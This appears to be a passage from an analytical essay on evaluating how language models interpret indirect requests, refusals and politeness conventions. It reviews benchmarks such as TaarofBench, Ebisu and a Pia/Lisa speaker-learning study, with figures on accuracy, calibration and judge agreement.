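If the four cases are equally common, a model that takes every mention of a difficulty as a refusal gets 75 percent of the test right without learning anything about either speaker. It gets 50 percent on the shared phrase, so the builder should report accuracy on that phrase separately.

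Filling all four cells also removes a shortcut. If every indirect speaker in the test disliked Fridays, a model could answer correctly about them by learning that people who write formally turn down Friday meetings.

The test should use people whose replies the model has never seen, because otherwise it may recognise the person instead of working out their convention from the conversation. The builder can add each person's earlier replies to the conversation a few at a time and plot accuracy against the number of replies. With the reply table, two anchor items were usually enough to identify a speaker's convention, so a model that needs ten is learning slowly.

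Accuracy doesn't measure a model's confidence, and the usual check on confidence, calibration, can also mislead. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the replies to which it assigns a 0.80 probability of refusal are refusals. In the evenly split group, "it might be difficult" is a refusal 80 percent of the time, so a model that answered 0.80 every time would look perfectly calibrated. But it would overestimate the probability of refusal for direct speakers and underestimate it for indirect speakers. The builder should check calibration separately for each convention, or use log loss, which rewards a model for telling the speakers apart.

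The right answer also has to come from the speaker. An outside annotator who reads "it might be difficult" has to guess what she means, just as the assistant does, and if both guess wrong in the same way, the mistake will count as a success. The tester can ask the speaker privately what she wants before she replies, or assign her a preference. Paying her for being understood is risky because she might drop the habit the test is about.

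The number-guessing game in *On the Same Wavelength?* has a good standard for a correct reading, because the right answer was the number the clue-giver had to convey. But the researchers used other people's guesses to pick the best clue for each number, and gave only those clues to the language models. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model understands a good clue, but it leaves out speakers who are hard to read, whom an assistant also has to interpret.

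### When a language model plays the user or marks the answers

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model to play the user, grade the replies, or both. If this model and the one being tested were trained on much the same text, they may share a convention that real users don't have. Suppose the simulated user says "it might be difficult" only to refuse. A tested model that also interprets the phrase as a refusal would be right every time, but with the direct speaker in the reply table, it would be right about that phrase only half the time.

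Language models have their own habits when refusing requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that they refused explicitly 90 percent of the time, never hedged, and gave an explanation before refusing in only 3 percent of cases. In the video recordings of everyday life, most people who refused gave only a reason. However, the models were acting as assistants refusing users, and a model told to play a shy employee may refuse differently.

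Zhao and Hawkins found that language models continued to hedge and keep their distance when praising good work, while people did so less. They warn that people may take such praise as more negative than the model's actual rating. A listener trained on simulated reviewers could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real reviewer's hedges as a matter of style. Human raters nevertheless preferred the models' feedback to other people's in 66 percent of comparisons, so a simulated user can seem natural and still hedge more than people do when giving praise.

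Models also behave differently in different languages. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), when models objected to a factual error in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, they mostly did so only indirectly. The paper relates this to high-context cultures, but that label is too weak a predictor of how people actually speak to show that the models talk like them.

A simulated user might come to resemble the assistant during the conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models take over one side of existing English dialogues. The models tended to match the length and reuse the words of the other speaker's last turn. They matched length significantly more than the original human speaker in 62.5 percent of comparisons, and reused words more in 79.2 percent. Models trained to follow instructions generally copied less. The same tendency can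 make an assistant look perceptive, because it may answer a hint with a hint without knowing what the user wants.

Agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that either one is right. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had two language models decide whether answers in six languages were refusals. The two judges agreed closely in every language, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But when a native speaker of Telugu reviewed 320 of the main judge's labels, kappa was only 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements, so the problem probably had a specific cause. Native speakers of the other Indian languages agreed with the main judge about as well as the second model did, so model judges can work.

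Some tests use the same model for nearly every step. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tailor health advice to 60 invented people from six cultures, after reading earlier conversations that showed which customs each person kept. GPT-5.2 generated those conversations, helped select the health questions, wrote the checklists for marking the advice and applied them, and was one of the five models tested. It also got the highest score when the models had to infer the customs from the conversations. It may have been better at the task, or the conversations and the marking may have reflected its own biases. On a sample of 50 answers, its marks agreed with those of two human annotators 64 and 62 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74 percent of the time.

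Two features of the study are still worth copying. Each invented person keeps some of their culture's customs and avoids others, so a model can't succeed by applying a stereotype. And in one condition, the prompt states which customs the person keeps, which tests whether the model can act on a habit separately from whether it can infer one. GPT-5.2 accommodated the customs that people kept 6.5 percent of the time when it had to infer them and 22.2 percent of the time when the prompt listed them. Better inference alone would therefore not have fixed most of its failures. With no information about the person, it met 47.3 percent of the requirements for customs that people avoided, presumably because advice that ignores a custom often suits someone who doesn't keep it.

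### Ritual politeness in Persian

TaarofBench, by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, is the best-known test in this area. It covers *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness in which people decline offers they want and make offers they don't expect anyone to accept. In each of 450 role-plays, the model plays one person and replies to a single remark from another. For example, when an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. Taarof is expected in 70 percent of the role-plays and out of place in the rest, such as one where an employee offers the chief executive a traditional drink and declining could seem disrespectful.

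The researchers took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed it. They then used GPT-4 to grade whether each answer met the expectation, and its grades matched human judgements on 94 percent of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the role-plays. The heritage speakers in the table have a Persian-speaking background but are less familiar with the norms than native speakers.

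| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with taarof. Each human group had only 11 members, so the human figures are rough. Native speakers also departed from the expected answer in nearly a fifth of the cases that called for taarof, which suggests the published descriptions don't fit every speaker or situation.

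The mix of role-plays also affects the overall score. The models scored between 52 and 56 percent across the whole test, but a model that always performed taarof, and did so correctly, would have scored 70 percent despite responding wrongly to everyone who wanted a straight answer.

Translating the role-plays into Persian raised every model's score on those that called for taarof. GPT-4o gained 33 points, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent, and the smallest gain was 11 points. The English prompts evidently didn't draw out all that the models had learned about taarof, even though they said that the scene was in Iran. Leaving out the mention of Iran made little difference for the three larger models. The convention they apply seems to depend on the language of the prompt, but real users can keep their own conventions when they write in another language.

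The researchers also tried to teach taarof to Llama 3, a small open model that initially scored 37.2 percent on the test role-plays where taarof was expected. Including twelve examples in the prompt raised this to 57.6 percent, and ordinary fine-tuning on good answers raised it to 59.0. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 79.5 percent, close to native speakers' score. The score on role-plays where taarof was out of place also rose, from 63.0 to 70.4 percent, so the model hadn't just learned to refuse everything. However, GPT-4 wrote some of the training answers and also marked the results, so part of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's judgments of taarof more closely.

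General politeness was a poor measure of whether replies followed taarof. A standard classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent were appropriate when taarof was expected. For example, warmly thanking the taxi driver for the free ride is polite by the classifier's standard but inappropriate under taarof.

Some answers were also correct for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6 percent of cases when the other person was a woman and 30.9 percent when the other person was a man, although the expected behaviour was the same. In one restaurant scene, it insisted on paying a woman's bill because it was customary for the man to pay. A test that scores only the final action would count this as correct.

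All five models date from 2024, so the scores are not a guide to current systems. A larger limitation for our purpose is that TaarofBench mostly tests whether a model can perform the ritual itself. The model has to begin the ritual or carry it on in about three-quarters of the role-plays, and has to recognise a ritual remark and respond to it in the other 25.5 percent. Even those role-plays don't specify what the other person really wants. A tester could adapt the taxi scene by deciding what each driver wants. Most would expect the fare, but one might be the passenger's old neighbour and mean the offer sincerely. The model would then have to say how likely a given driver is to want the money.

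### Indirect requests and refusals

More recent models often recognise an indirect request. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, tested eight models on 45 English and 57 Korean items. Each item has a picture of a scene, a remark by someone in it, and four possible purposes for the remark. The researchers graded the remarks by how much they leave unsaid:

| Kind of request | Example | English, average score | Korean, average score |
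|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | "Can you open the window?" | 80% | 77% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 85% | 58% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 45% | 50% |

Five small open models pull the averages down. Gemini 3 answered 93 percent of all the English items and 88 percent of the Korean ones correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 82 and 78 percent correctly. Mild hints were harder even for these two models, which averaged 70 percent in English and 75 percent in Korean.

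Kim and colleagues checked whether the pictures mattered by shuffling them so that each remark came with an unrelated scene. Most scores fell, which they take as evidence that the models use the context. But Gemini 3 still got 80 percent of the English items right with the wrong pictures, when guessing would give 25 percent, so the remark and the answer options must often have been enough by themselves. Pairing the same remark with two pictures that call for different answers would remove this shortcut.

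Every remark in the test is also a request of some kind, so the test can't measure how often a model mistakes a mere comment, such as one about the air, for a request. An assistant that made this mistake constantly would be exhausting to work with.

Hints can also be so mild that people disagree about what they mean, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model reads hints badly. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) describes a test that both people and models took, so the models' scores can be compared with people's.

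The refusal test closest to the scheduling problem comes from Japanese business. *Ebisu* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 real questions and answers from investor briefings and shareholder meetings at four companies. Models had to place each answer on a five-point scale from strong refusal (−2) to strong commitment (+2). The best of 22 models, Llama 4 Scout, matched the experts' label 61 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5 and 52 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

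With 94 answers, the top score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order of the leading models means little. Some low scores probably have nothing to do with understanding Japanese. GPT-4o got 3 percent, far below the 20 percent expected from random labels, which suggests that it failed to answer in the required form. The score also weights all errors equally, so mistaking a weak refusal for a strong one counts the same as mistaking it for a promise.

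Peng and colleagues report that models trained mainly on English often labelled indirect refusals as weak agreement. If so, these models make the same mistake as the assistant that searches for a room after being told "it might be difficult." Part of the evidence is that such models gave higher average ratings than versions adapted to Japanese, 0.98 against 0.84 for one pair. But a higher average indicates a mistake only if the true average is lower. In another pair, the Japanese version's average was much lower (−0.85 against 0.38), yet that version got only 2 percent of the labels right. Counting how many refusals each model labelled as agreement would be better evidence.

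Two experts in Japanese finance labeled the answers and agreed closely (kappa 0.88). This shows that informed listeners read the answers alike, which is useful for a system that has to read them as investors do, but not what the companies intended. For some answers, a tester could look up what the company later did, though the company may have changed its plans after answering.

### Learning which speaker to trust

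These tests present each remark once, so a model can't learn anything about the person who made it. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn about a speaker, using two invented speakers called Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Both tell the model how to build structures from coloured blocks, and both sometimes leave out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker might tell the model to stack three blue blocks and then "two blocks" to the left of them. A listener would naturally infer that the two blocks are also blue.

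Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which eight are complete and 12 leave something out. The natural inference about what is missing is always right for Pia, but it is right for Lisa in only four of the 12 cases. After each attempt, the model sees the structure that the speaker had in mind. That structure is the correct answer, so the same wording can mean different things when Pia and Lisa use it.

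In the first experiment, three models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure, over 30 sessions per model. In the second, they earned 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could also ask one question per instruction, but lost 5 points if they did. The confidence figures in the table come from the researchers' statistical model and cover only the incomplete instructions.

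| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the natural inference with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Made the natural inference with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Confidence with Pia | 3.36 | 2.92 | 3.35 |
| Confidence with Lisa | 2.75 | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| Questions to Pia | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were allowed | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

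All three models made the natural inference without any examples, and were accurate and confident when the instructions were complete, whoever gave them. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1 lost the most confidence with Lisa, Gemini lost about half as much, and Claude hardly changed. People tested on the same instructions in an earlier study showed a larger gap between the two speakers than any of the models. Gemini's confidence also stayed low when it moved from Lisa to Pia, which people's rarely did.

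A listener who can't ask should keep making the natural inference but with much less confidence, because the colour Lisa leaves out matches the previous one a third of the time, and any other particular colour is probably less likely. Claude kept both the inference and most of its confidence. GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less confident but sometimes guessed at random. Some people did the same, while others kept the inference and lowered their ratings.

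When the models could ask questions, their doubts about Lisa had almost no effect on whom they questioned. Under the scoring rule, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of guessing right is below 75 percent, so a listener that knows the speakers should ask Lisa about all 12 gaps and Pia about none. GPT-5.1 questioned neither, although its ratings had distinguished the two speakers best. Gemini questioned both about nearly every gap, and Claude asked Lisa only one more question than Pia.

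This lowered the models' scores. A listener who knew both speakers from the start and built without mistakes would score 340 points over the 40 instructions. One who never asked questions and always made the natural inference would score 240. The published accuracy and question counts imply scores of about 225 for Claude, 184 for GPT-5.1 and 166 for Gemini. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but lost the advantage by asking Pia unnecessary questions. These averages come from only four sessions per model, so small differences between them mean little.

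People did distinguish modestly between the speakers when they asked questions. In the earlier study, the 40 participants who asked at least one question, half of the total, asked on 37.1 percent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 percent of Pia's. They got no answers and lost no points for asking, so their totals aren't comparable with the models', but the difference between the speakers is informative.

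Lisa's omissions are mistakes that follow no rule, so a listener can only learn to stop relying on them. The indirect speaker's "it might be difficult" follows a rule that a listener can learn. The test would be more useful for refusals if it added a third speaker whose omissions also follow a rule. For example, whenever she leaves out a colour, she could mean the colour of the first structure on the board. A model that could learn this convention would stop asking her questions, while one that could only learn to distrust her omissions would keep asking.

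At the end of the confidence experiment, the researchers asked each model to compare the two speakers. All three correctly identified Pia as easier to follow but attributed this to Lisa leaving out more information, when each speaker had given 12 incomplete instructions. A builder who tested an assistant by asking it to describe its user would have got a plausible but wrong answer, even from GPT-5.1, whose confidence had followed the real difference between the speakers.
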